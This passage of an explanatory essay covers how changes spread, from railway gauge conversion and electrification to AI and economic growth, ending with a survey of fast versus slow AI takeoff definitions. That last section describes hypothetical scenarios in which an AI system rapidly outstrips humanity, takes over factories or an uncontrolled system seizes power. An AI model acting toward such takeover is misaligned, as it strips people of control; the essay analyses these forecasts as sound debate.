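It is hard to measure people's thresholds across a whole country, so Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for signs of coupling in the shape of the change instead. Their model comes from the physics of magnets and is equivalent to the equation above, except that their J is half as large because they coded the two choices as +1 and −1.

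They plotted the speed of each change over time, which gave a peak. Without coupling, a country that changes twice as fast takes half as long, so the peak's height is proportional to 1/width. When coupling is almost strong enough to cause a jump, part of the population changes very quickly and the rest changes slowly before or after, as in the row of the table where J is 25. The height is then proportional to 1/width^(2/3), so halving the width raises the height by only 59 percent instead of doubling it.

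Michard and Bouchaud tested this on three kinds of data:

- **Birth rates.** For a dozen European countries between 1950 and 2000, the estimated exponent was 0.71, with an error of 0.11.
- **Mobile phones.** For five European countries between 1994 and 2003, it was 0.62, with an error of 0.07. (The paper's abstract swaps these two exponents.)
- **Applause.** For concert audiences of about a thousand in one Paris studio, it was 0.64, with an error of 0.07. Some applause faded over more than ten seconds. Two recordings ended in under a second, which Michard and Bouchaud took to be the jumps that the model predicts for strong coupling.

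All three exponents are close to two thirds and well below 1. Michard and Bouchaud admit that no single fit is very impressive, but they find the agreement between such different cases encouraging. The agreement is some evidence for coupling, but five countries is a tiny sample, and errors in the measured widths could make an exponent of 1 look smaller. A mixed population could also produce a similar pattern without imitation, if some couples responded quickly to the contraceptive pill while others had fewer children for slower reasons. Applause is a cleaner test, although a presenter walking back on stage could also stop the clapping within a second.

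The model also allows for change that falls between a single event and many separate ones. Close to the point where a jump becomes possible, units switch together in groups called avalanches. Most avalanches are small, but a few are very large. At that point, an avalanche ten times as large as another is about 180 times as rare. Michard and Bouchaud could not test this because they had no data on individual avalanches.

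### Thirteen thousand miles of railway

American railways began with many gauges, or distances between the rails. By the early 1880s, most regions had converted to the standard gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but about three quarters of the track in the South still had a gauge of 5 feet. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the southern railways changed the gauge of this track in about 36 hours.

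These railways had little reason to convert alone. If a company on the edge of the region did so, it would only move the break in gauge from one end of its line to the other. A company in the interior that converted alone would cut itself off from its neighbours and lose money. Both would gain far more if everyone converted.

The southern railroads also had a way to agree, because most of them belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates. At its convention in July 1885, the members decided to convert the following year, and in February 1886 they committed to doing so on 31 May and 1 June. In the weeks beforehand, crews prepared the track and altered the wheels of some engines and cars. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Workers then moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track, and trains were running again by midday on 1 June. The new gauge was half an inch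 wider than the standard but compatible with it. The share of southern track that standard-gauge trains could use rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

In the threshold model, the incentive rises until one railway gains from converting alone and sets off the rest. The railways did not have to wait for that because they agreed to convert together. The cartel also kept freight rates up, so the companies could recover the cost. Gross thinks that without collusion or mergers the conversion might not have happened then or on that scale. That seems right about a conversion completed in two days, but two large lines to the Midwest had already converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their rivals. Without collusion or mergers, a slower series of conversions might well have followed.

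The conversion changed the track abruptly, but freight traffic shifted gradually. Gross compared railways with steamships, which the break in gauge had never affected, on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. On the shorter routes, where the delay at the break had been a larger part of the cost, the railways' average share of freight rose from 40 to 56 percent. The gap between rail and steamship traffic kept growing until about 1890. Gross found no effect on total shipments, and the rates the cartel charged merchants hardly changed.

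### Sweden changes sides

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. At 4:50 in the morning, the few vehicles still allowed on the roads stopped, moved to the other side and waited until 5:00 to drive on.

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, drivers' choices were very strongly coupled, since anyone who changed sides alone was likely to crash. Drivers also had very similar thresholds for switching, because almost any driver would keep right once the oncoming traffic did. Public preference mattered much less. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters chose to stay on the left, but parliament approved the change in 1963 anyway.

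The government then spent four years on preparation. Workers removed or replaced about 350,000 road signs and put up traffic signals under black plastic, to be uncovered on the day. More than 90 percent of drivers already had cars with the steering wheel on the left, as in countries that drive on the right, so most cars needed little more than new headlamps.

The vehicles that changed sides together were largely the ones whose movements depended on each other. Cars, buses and surviving trams changed together because they shared the streets. Railways and the Stockholm metro had their own tracks and stayed on the left. Iceland, whose drivers never met Swedish traffic at home, changed eight months later.

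### Two changes of internet protocol

The internet has gone through one change with a single switching day and another that has lasted decades. Its forerunner, the ARPANET, was a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. Its computers communicated using a set of rules called NCP, which did not work well across different kinds of networks. Postel's *NCP/TCP transition plan* (1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch to TCP/IP, which the internet still uses.

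For the year before, relay computers would pass messages between the old and new systems, and many other computers would run both. Postel included a projection, which he called rather speculative:

| Date | Computers able to use TCP/IP | Computers using only TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 22 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| July 1982 | 135 of 225 | 40 of 225 |
| 31 December 1982 | 250 of 250 | 80 of 250 |
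| 1 January 1983 | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 |

On this plan, the network would gain the new system over a year and lose the old one overnight.

Computers seem to have kept joining the new system for weeks after the deadline. On 11 January, Smallberg (1983), in *Who Talks TCP?*, tried to reach the 147 computers officially listed as offering remote login over TCP, and 105 accepted the connection. In a repeat survey on 22 February, 181 of 234 did. Some of the computers that didn't accept may have been switched off, but both the number listed and the number that accepted grew between the surveys.

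The later change is from IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that most of the early internet used, to IPv6, which has far more addresses. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* dates the design of IPv6 to 1998. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, when Google measured it at 50.10 percent. The share was 73 percent in France but only 10 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Egypt. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower world figure, 42 percent, because APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, weights each country by its estimated number of internet users.

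Part of the contrast comes from authority, since the Defense Department could order a few hundred computers to convert but nobody can order the whole internet to. APNIC also points out that older companies had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return on that investment, while newer ones, such as Reliance Jio's mobile network in India, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6, so in the model's terms the thresholds were far apart. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) adds that the designers of many protocols had not made them easy to replace.

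### What adapters do to coupling

IPv4 and IPv6 are not directly compatible, but networks can translate between them. Large content companies can also offer a website over both, even if the website's own computers use only one. A company that stays with IPv4 therefore loses little when others move.

Suppose a connection to everyone is worth v, and an adapter preserves a fraction q of the value of connections between the old and new systems. When a share s has switched, a unit on the new system gets v × [s + q(1 − s)], and a unit on the old system gets v × [(1 − s) + qs]. The gain from switching is the difference:

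v(1 − q)(2s − 1)

This gain rises by 2v(1 − q) as s goes from 0 to 1, so the coupling is J = 2v(1 − q). An adapter that preserves half the value halves the coupling, and a perfect adapter removes it. The adapter also reduces the penalty for switching first from v to v(1 − q).

With v at 20 and the same thresholds and rising incentive as before, adoption without an adapter goes from 10 to 90 percent in half a year. If an adapter preserves half the value, adoption reaches 10 percent eight years earlier but 90 percent about a year later. With a perfect adapter, it reaches 10 percent sixteen years earlier and 90 percent nine years later. An adapter therefore brings forward the start of adoption but keeps the old technology in use longer.

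Adapters also let dial and manual telephone exchanges share a network for decades. The southern railways had an adapter too, but it worked poorly. Where the gauge changed, steam hoists lifted each car so that workers could swap its wheel assembly for one of the other width. The railways had to keep yards full of spare wheels, and cars on mismatched wheels had to run slowly, damaged the track and sometimes risked tipping over on curves. A common gauge therefore kept much of its advantage, and each railway's best choice of gauge still depended on what the others used.

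The ARPANET's relays let people convert at different times during 1982, but Postel planned to shut them down on the switching day. After that, a computer that used only the old system would be cut off, which would restore the coupling just when the organisers wanted everyone to finish. No one can do the same to IPv4. Weak coupling may not be the only reason for IPv6's slow progress, because address translation also reduces the need for new addresses by letting many devices share one IPv4 address.

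### Dependence or a common shock?

Units can change together without depending on one another if they all respond to a common shock. If a government offers bakeries a grant for kneading machines that expires on 31 December, hundreds may buy one in December even if no baker cares what the others do. In the equation, J is zero and s jumps because F jumps. With strong coupling, s can jump even while F rises smoothly. A graph of total purchases could look the same in both cases.

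The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the change. Persuading ten bakers to wait prevents only ten purchases after a common shock, but might prevent nearly all the purchases if the bakers' decisions are strongly coupled.

The most direct evidence of dependence is what a unit would gain by switching alone. Gross's southern railways would have gained little or lost money by doing so, which shows that they depended on each other. A baker who can use the grant gains just as much whether or not anyone else uses it. It also helps to check whether the common incentive jumped, for instance because a price fell or a law took effect. Michard and Bouchaud assumed that the incentive changed smoothly but didn't measure it.

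Isolated units also help show whether a simultaneous change came from a shared outside cause or from dependence between the units. A bakery that had no contact with other bakeries would still respond to the grant, but a railway that connected to no other lines would have had no reason to change its gauge.

Wide variation between groups that face the same conditions also suggests coupling within each group. If a hundred people each decide independently, with a 50 percent chance of joining a riot, between 40 and 60 join in about 96 percent of crowds. In about half of Granovetter's random crowds, at most one person riots, while in others many do, because coupling magnifies small differences. Similar behaviour across groups is harder to interpret, since it could come from a common shock or from coupling between the groups.

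Michard and Bouchaud ran into this problem when they studied crime in the United States. Crime rose sharply during the 1960s, but it followed almost the same path in every state, so they had no differences in height and width to test. They suggested that Americans behave more uniformly than Europeans, but a nationwide cause would fit the figures equally well.

Their European data are more informative. Birth rates fell quickly over a short period in West Germany and more slowly over a longer one in Portugal, so they thought it implausible that a sudden external cause, such as the arrival of the pill, explained the whole fall. But the pill may have become available more gradually in some countries than in others.

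The mobile-phone data point to both causes. Growth peaked in all five countries within a few months of spring 2000, which suggests that a shared cause, such as cheaper phones, determined the timing. But the peak was much sharper in Germany than in Italy. Either stronger coupling or more similar thresholds among Germans could explain the difference, since the jump condition depends on the strength of coupling, J, relative to the spread of thresholds, d.

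## When does dependence spread a change out, or hold back its effect?

Coupling tends to concentrate a change in a short time, but prerequisites and complements usually spread it out. A prerequisite is a change that one unit must finish before another can begin its own, so it fixes the order of the changes and can cause long waits between them. Complements are inputs that depend on one another, so improving some has little effect until the others improve too. The electrification of American factories involved both.

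### Forty years from the first factory motor

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors replaced this system.

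| Step | Dates |
|---|---|
| Thomas Edison sells electric power | from 1882 |
| A motor replaces the steam engine but turns the same shafts | from about 1883 |
| Each motor drives a group of machines through a short shaft | from the early 1890s, still a major method in the First World War |
| Utilities have more generating capacity than all industrial plants combined | after about 1914 |
| Each machine has its own motor | in a few factories before 1900, the most common method by the 1920s |

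The earliest motors saved manufacturers very little. Even driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by only 20 to 25 percent, and fuel was at most about 3 percent of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1 percent of that cost.

The large gains came from rearranging the factory. Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could place them in the order of the work, run cranes where the belts had been, and change one department without stopping the others. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same machines, floor space and workers.

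These steps were separate events if we count them by the group that carried them out. Power companies built the stations, toolmakers redesigned their lathes to take motors, and manufacturers rebuilt their plants. One step didn't guarantee the next, and a shoe factory in Maine kept using electricity to turn its old line shafts until 1962. But everything from Edison's first sales to the rebuilt factories of the 1920s was a single event lasting more than forty years if we count by common cause.

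### What were the manufacturers waiting for?

A manufacturer can start rebuilding only when the last prerequisite is in place:

completion date = date of the last prerequisite + time needed to rebuild

Suppose toolmakers start selling suitable machines in 1908, cheap power reaches the town in 1916, and the old factory is not worth replacing until 1922. If rebuilding takes two years, the new factory opens in 1924. That is 41 years after the first factory motor, but rebuilding takes up only two of them. If cheap power had arrived five years earlier, the opening date would have been the same.

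The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of this kind of delay. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), he and Gavin Wright give two main reasons for it. The switch gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when utility rates fell substantially. Most manufacturers also had serviceable plants designed for steam or water power, and it didn't pay to scrap them.

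Devine's figures for the capacity of factory engines and motors support the second reason. The third column of this table is total horsepower multiplied by the share that was not electric.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Other drive, million horsepower | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | over 9 | 146 | 70 |
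| 1909 | 25% | 14 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 14 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 9.5 | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, the electric share doubled while the older kinds of drive hardly shrank. Manufacturers were adding motors and keeping what they had. They didn't start getting rid of old capacity faster than they installed it until the 1920s. The two years in the example are an assumption, because neither Devine nor David and Wright timed a typical conversion. Still, these figures fit factories waiting to convert much better than they fit thousands of factories slowly rebuilding.

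The last two columns show when the effect appeared. The electric share rose by at least 20 percentage points in each of the three decades. Output per hour rose by 14 percent in the first, 12 percent in the second and 72 percent in the third. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, then rose by half. Electrification therefore looks gradual when measured by the spread of motors but abrupt when measured by productivity.

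David (1990) wrote that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". A simple explanation for factories is that electric motors supplied less than a twentieth of their power in 1900. It is more puzzling that productivity still hadn't jumped by 1919, when motors supplied more than half.

### Was it really electricity?

David and Wright themselves think a purely technological explanation is inadequate. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. War and then legislation stopped this, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. These practices suited electrified plants, where a single disruption could hold up the whole flow of work, but they would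 probably have raised productivity even without electrification. Firms were also investing heavily in new plant, and many were copying Henry Ford's assembly methods.

Crocker's figures suggest that these other causes mattered a good deal. Even if every factory in the country had gained 30 percent from electric drive during the 1920s, other causes would still have had to raise output per hour by another third to produce the 72 percent increase. His figures came from early adopters, who may have exaggerated, but the figures also predate twenty years of improvements in factory design.

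Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which points to a common cause, but that cause could be more expensive labour, which affected all of them, rather than electricity. Better evidence for electricity is that the industries that electrified more also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. Even this could be partly because booming industries built new factories, which they would have done with or without electric motors.

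Part of the measured rise in electrification from 53 to 78 percent in the 1920s came from factories installing more motor capacity for the same work. A factory with a motor on every machine needed five to seven times as much capacity as one that drove the same machines in groups, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load.

The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) found a long lag between invention and faster productivity growth for steam, electricity and information technology. The lag for electricity was about 36 years counting from the first factory motor, but roughly two to five years counting from the arrival of cheap utility power. A forecaster who expects every new technology to take decades because electricity did is assuming that each technology's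 prerequisites will take as long as electricity's did. David (1989) warned against taking his own comparison between dynamos and computers too literally.

### Substitutes and complements

The old factory layout was a bottleneck, the input or step that limits total output. How much a bottleneck limits output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, a cost-cutting firm will use about σ percent more of it relative to the other.

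A constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ stays the same whatever quantities the firm uses. For two equally important inputs, A and B, output Y is:

Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula raises each input to the power r, averages the results, and then takes the r-th root. As σ grows without limit, r approaches 1 and output approaches the ordinary average of A and B. The two inputs are then perfect substitutes, so plenty of A makes up for a lack of B. As σ falls to zero, output approaches the smaller of the two. A and B are then perfect complements, and extra A is useless without extra B. Coey (2026) uses this case, Y = min(A, B), for jobs in which AI can do one part of the work but not the other.

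Suppose A and B both start at 1, and A then increases while B stays the same.

| Elasticity, σ | Output when A reaches 100 | Output when A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | infinite |
| 2 | 30.3 | infinite |
| 1 | 10 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is 1 or higher, increasing one input, A, can raise output without limit. When it is below 1, output stays finite even if A is infinite, and most of the possible gain comes long before A reaches 100.

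### A process that runs a hundred times faster

The same thing happens when steps have to follow one another. Suppose a product takes one person 100 hours to make, and a machine can do any automated step 100 times as fast. If a share a of the original hours is automated, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/100)

| Share automated | Hours per product | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
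| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 50 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the inputs are the speeds of the steps, it has the same form as the constant-elasticity function with σ = 0.5.

If engineers automate another tenth of the original work every year, the process is twice as fast after five years and nine times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, it becomes a hundred times as fast. Steady automation produces this late surge because, by the end of the ninth year, the few remaining manual hours take up nearly all the time.

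The hours needed for each product fall by 9.9 every year. A customer waiting for a single order therefore sees steady improvement, while the manufacturer, counting products per month, sees output grow elevenfold in a single year.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes one stage of production at an electric motor factory. An operator dipped circuit boards, soldered cables and checked the finished motors, taking 319 seconds per motor. A robot took over the soldering, which cut the stage to between 160 and 176 seconds and raised its throughput by 81 to 99 percent. But each motor needed nearly 3,200 seconds of work in total, so the estimated gain for the whole process was only about 5 percent. Even eliminating the stage would have raised output by only 11 percent.

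That estimate adds up the time for all the stages, as if the same people worked through them in turn. If each stage had its own staff, total output would depend on the slowest stage, so the robot might have nearly doubled production or not raised it at all.

The hundredfold example similarly assumes that the worker can spend all the time the machine saves on the remaining steps. If half the steps were automated but specialists still did each of the others at the old pace, output would not rise. The economic model in *GATE* (2025) assumes that workers can move freely from automated tasks to the rest, which weakens the bottleneck. The experience of the telephone operators who ended up in lower-paid work suggests that real workers often find such moves harder.

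### When one failure ruins the product

In the bottlenecks so far, a slow step delays the product. In the O-ring model, a bad step ruins it. Michael Kremer published this model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, each step has a quality q between 0 and 1, which can represent its chance of success, and output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

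output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product goes through ten steps and each works 90 percent of the time, only 35 percent of products are sound. Raising one step to 99 percent saves about 3.5 more products in every hundred. If the other nine steps already work 99 percent of the time, the same improvement saves 8.2. This is why a more reliable machine at one step makes the people at the other steps more valuable, a point about automation that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes from the economist David Autor.

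A late surge can happen here too. Suppose a product works only if all ten steps in making it succeed. Each step starts with a 50 percent chance of success, and engineers perfect one step every year. At first about one product in a thousand works. That share doubles every year, so half of the final output is added in the tenth year. In this model, failures are independent and nobody can repair them. An inspector who caught faults halfway through would weaken the dependence considerably.

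In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, so automating one task lets the worker spend more time on the others and do them better. A firm can therefore profit from automating several tasks together even when automating any one of them alone would lose money.

In a small example, a worker divides the day equally among three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the fraction of the day spent on it. If a perfect product is worth £100, this worker's product is worth a third of a third of a third of that, or £3.70. A machine that can do any one task costs £15 a day.

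| Machines bought | Value at machine quality 0.58, after paying for machines | Value at machine quality 0.59, after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £3.70 | £3.70 |
| 1 | −£0.50 | −£0.25 |
| 2 | £3.64 | £4.81 |

With two machines, the worker can spend the whole day on the remaining task and do it perfectly. When machine quality rises from 0.58 to 0.59, the firm switches from buying no machines to buying two, and its product becomes more than nine times as valuable before costs. A third machine would lower the value, because the worker does the remaining task better than a machine would. Complements can therefore hold back adoption and then cause several tasks to change at once, even if the machines improve smoothly and no other firm has adopted them.

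### Baumol's slow sector

The economist William Baumol applied the same reasoning to whole sectors in the 1960s. Imagine 100 workers who each make one shirt or give one haircut a day, and customers who always want equal numbers of both. Then only shirt-making becomes more productive.

| Shirts per shirt-maker per day | Shirts and haircuts produced, each | Share of workers cutting hair |
|---|---|---|
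| 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 67 | 67% |
| 4 | 80 | 80% |
| 8 | 89 | 89% |
| 100 | 99 | 99% |

The first doubling in shirt-making raises total output by a third, the next by a fifth, and the one after that by a ninth. A hundredfold improvement doesn't quite double total output. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a similar example in which AI speeds up writing a hundredfold but leaves construction unchanged.

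In the earlier example of a fast sector inside a slow economy, the fast sector came to dominate and total growth rose. If the two sectors' outputs are strong complements, the fast sector's output gets cheaper, workers leave that sector, and the slow sector comes to dominate instead. Total growth can therefore speed up or slow down, depending on σ, even when each sector progresses at a constant rate.

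Complements hold back an effect until the last obstacle is removed, but that obstacle may never be removed. In the hundredfold process, engineers kept reducing the slow part until they had eliminated it. Baumol's economy never has a late surge because haircuts never improve.

### How much do weak links slow growth?

Economists often call essential, hard-to-improve tasks weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed attempt to quantify them in a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

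In their model, people or machines can do any task, whichever is cheaper, but one task is a poor substitute for another. They set σ at 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's income, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Making half of all paid work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti give 18), since that work makes up about a third of the economy. This second gain depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. It would be 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

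The assumption that "nothing else changes" is also strong. If everyone who had done the automated half of the work moved to the other half and did it equally well, the same production function would give a gain of 48 percent, which is two and a half times as much but still small given infinite productivity in the automated half.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

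Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes, and in the faster simulation income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the slower simulation, these two futures look the same for 75 years, so an economist could not tell from growth figures in 2090 whether an explosion was coming.

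These simulations rely on a rather fragile estimate of how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Based on its answers, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts faster change than the simulations do, with growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner.

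Weak links may delay benefits more than they delay harm. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that large gains require people to automate nearly all the links, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one. The ten-step process took a decade to reach full output when its steps were perfected one at a time, but ruining any single step would have cut output to zero in a day.

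### Can people redesign the work?

The obvious objection to all these models is that when one step holds up everything else, people look for a way to do without it. The worse the bottleneck, the more a firm gains from removing it. In the hundredfold process, suppose nine tenths of the work is automated and somebody finds that half of the remaining manual work is unnecessary. The process goes from 9 to 17 times its original speed, with no improvement in the machines.

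Jones and Tonetti partly account for redesign by defining tasks broadly. They treat tilling the soil as one task, and the ox-drawn plough and the tractor as better ways of doing it, so much redesign already appears in their model as higher productivity. But a fixed list of tasks is a poor way to represent steps that people abandon. In a large steam-powered factory, workers had to fill and adjust thousands of oilers on the overhead shafts every day. Putting a motor on each machine got rid of the shafts, so nobody needed to invent a machine to do the oiling.

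Some evidence also suggests that redesign has not yet overcome weak links. Computer chips now have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should be spending a growing share of their income on it. But according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Estimates of σ between capital and labour also tend to be below 1, and recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures cover decades in which managers had strong reason to reorganise around cheap computing, though they are weaker evidence about machines that could do the reorganising themselves.

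Redesign can also have prerequisites. Crocker told engineers in 1901 that electric drive could raise a factory's output by a fifth or more, mainly because it let manufacturers rearrange their factories. Before they could do this, most manufacturers still needed cheap utility power, new machine tools and a good reason to give up the old building.

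## What do fast and slow takeoff mean, and are the two sides timing the same thing?

The two sides are often timing different things. Some writers time how long a single AI system takes to overtake humanity, while others time how long the world economy takes to change or humans take to lose control. Two people can therefore expect the same future and disagree about whether its takeoff is fast. The two sides also expect different things to happen, so better definitions would not end the argument.

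### Six definitions

The debate took shape in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with Robin Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", or "foom", in which one AI system quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. Hanson thought no project would get that far ahead of its rivals. But he also expected fast change, and argued that intelligent machines could make the world economy double within months.

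Later writers measured takeoff in other ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used clock time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output in 2018. Tobias Baumann, who studies long-term risks from AI, suggested AI's share of the economy. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, counted the tasks that AI could do in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023).

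| Author | Unit | Quantity | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One AI system or project | Its abilities compared with everyone else's power to control it | Whether others can respond in time |
| Hanson | AI projects, and the world economy | The leading project's advantage over the rest, and growth in output | Earlier growth modes |
| Bostrom | The most advanced AI | Intelligence, from roughly human level to far beyond all of humanity combined | Clock time: minutes to days is fast, months or years moderate, decades or centuries slow |
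| Christiano | The world economy | Output | Slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year |
| Baumann | The world economy | Share of activity due to autonomous AI | Clock time, or time adjusted for the pace of economic or social change |
| Davidson | All AI systems together | Share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate | Years from 20 to 100 percent |

Some of these positions are now mainly of historical interest. Yudkowsky first based his case on an AI that improves itself, but later said that a hard takeoff didn't depend on this. Hanson expected the growth to come from software copies of human brains, which nobody has yet made. Christiano has moved somewhat towards expecting a fast takeoff. He put the chance of one at about 30 percent when he proposed his test and later raised it to between 40 and 50 percent, though nearly all of that covers futures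 that only just count as fast.

Davidson's dates have held up less well than his definition. His model predicted that AI would be able to do every cognitive task by about 2043, and assumed that investors would not fully recognise AI's potential until about 2034. A summary of the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten later in 2023 already described the second date as far too late.

Davidson's estimate of about three years from 20 to 100 percent starts with how much more computing it would take to train the 100 percent AI than the 20 percent one, using the methods of 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, his estimates run from ten times to a billion times as much, with ten thousand times the most likely. In one of his illustrations, the effective computing in the largest training run triples every year. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase would take more than eight years. In his full model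 it takes only about three, because investors spend more and AI speeds up research on chips and software. Davidson describes the size of the increase needed as very uncertain, so the three-year estimate is very uncertain too.

### Ability and its effects

Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counted a task as one AI could "readily" do if firms could profitably hand it over to AI with less than a year of preparation. He therefore timed what AI could do rather than its effect on the economy, and he warned that the two could change at different speeds. Regulation might hold back very capable AI for decades, so that the economy changed slowly even though AI's abilities had risen fast. Or regulation might keep AI out of the economy altogether until an uncontrolled system suddenly seized power.

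Forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether people are timing what AI can do or its effect on the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, far less than the 69-year gap between these two dates. The RAND researchers point out that someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

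### One future, two verdicts

Imagine thousands of companies use moderately capable AI from 2030, and world output doubles by early 2034. One laboratory then trains a system that is about as capable as a person on Friday and far more capable than all of humanity by Monday. The system takes over the world's factories, and output doubles again within a year.

This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output first doubled over four years, but fast by Bostrom's definition, because the step from human level to superintelligence took a weekend. It would also count as a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense. The answer is less clear on Baumann's measure, since AI's share of the economy could have been rising for years before that weekend.

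In this future, Christiano's test would have supported his view of AI even though that view was largely wrong. He expects a very powerful system to follow slightly weaker ones that could do nearly the same things, but the test only measures whether the economy grew quickly first, which could happen for other reasons.

### Can a slow takeoff arrive sooner?

The word "slow" is also misleading about timing, because a slow takeoff may happen earlier than a fast one. If AI starts helping with AI research early, progress speeds up early. Davidson notes that, for a given amount of computing needed to reach human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait, because weaker systems do less to speed up progress beforehand.

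Suppose that in one future AI starts to help noticeably with research in 2030 and reaches superintelligence in 2036. In another, AI is of little help until 2040, when a single discovery takes it to superintelligence within a week. The first takeoff lasts six years and the second a week, but the first ends four years before the second begins. A government that relaxed because experts predicted a "slow" takeoff would have made a serious mistake.

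Some writers therefore prefer "smooth" and "sharp", which describe the shape of the change. But a smooth takeoff can be very short. If superintelligence needs only three times as much computing as the first economically transformative AI, and computing triples every year, the two arrive a year apart however smooth the curve is. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson expects superintelligence between one and twelve months after human-level AI, which Bostrom would class as moderate. So a forecast needs to give the date, duration and shape separately.

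### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI. He thought weaker systems would already have radically transformed the world by then. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) tried to find out exactly where they differed.

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in many industries, and eventually to double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

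Part of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky was over what "sooner" meant. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later. Christiano was measuring back from the arrival of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was measuring forward from 2021.

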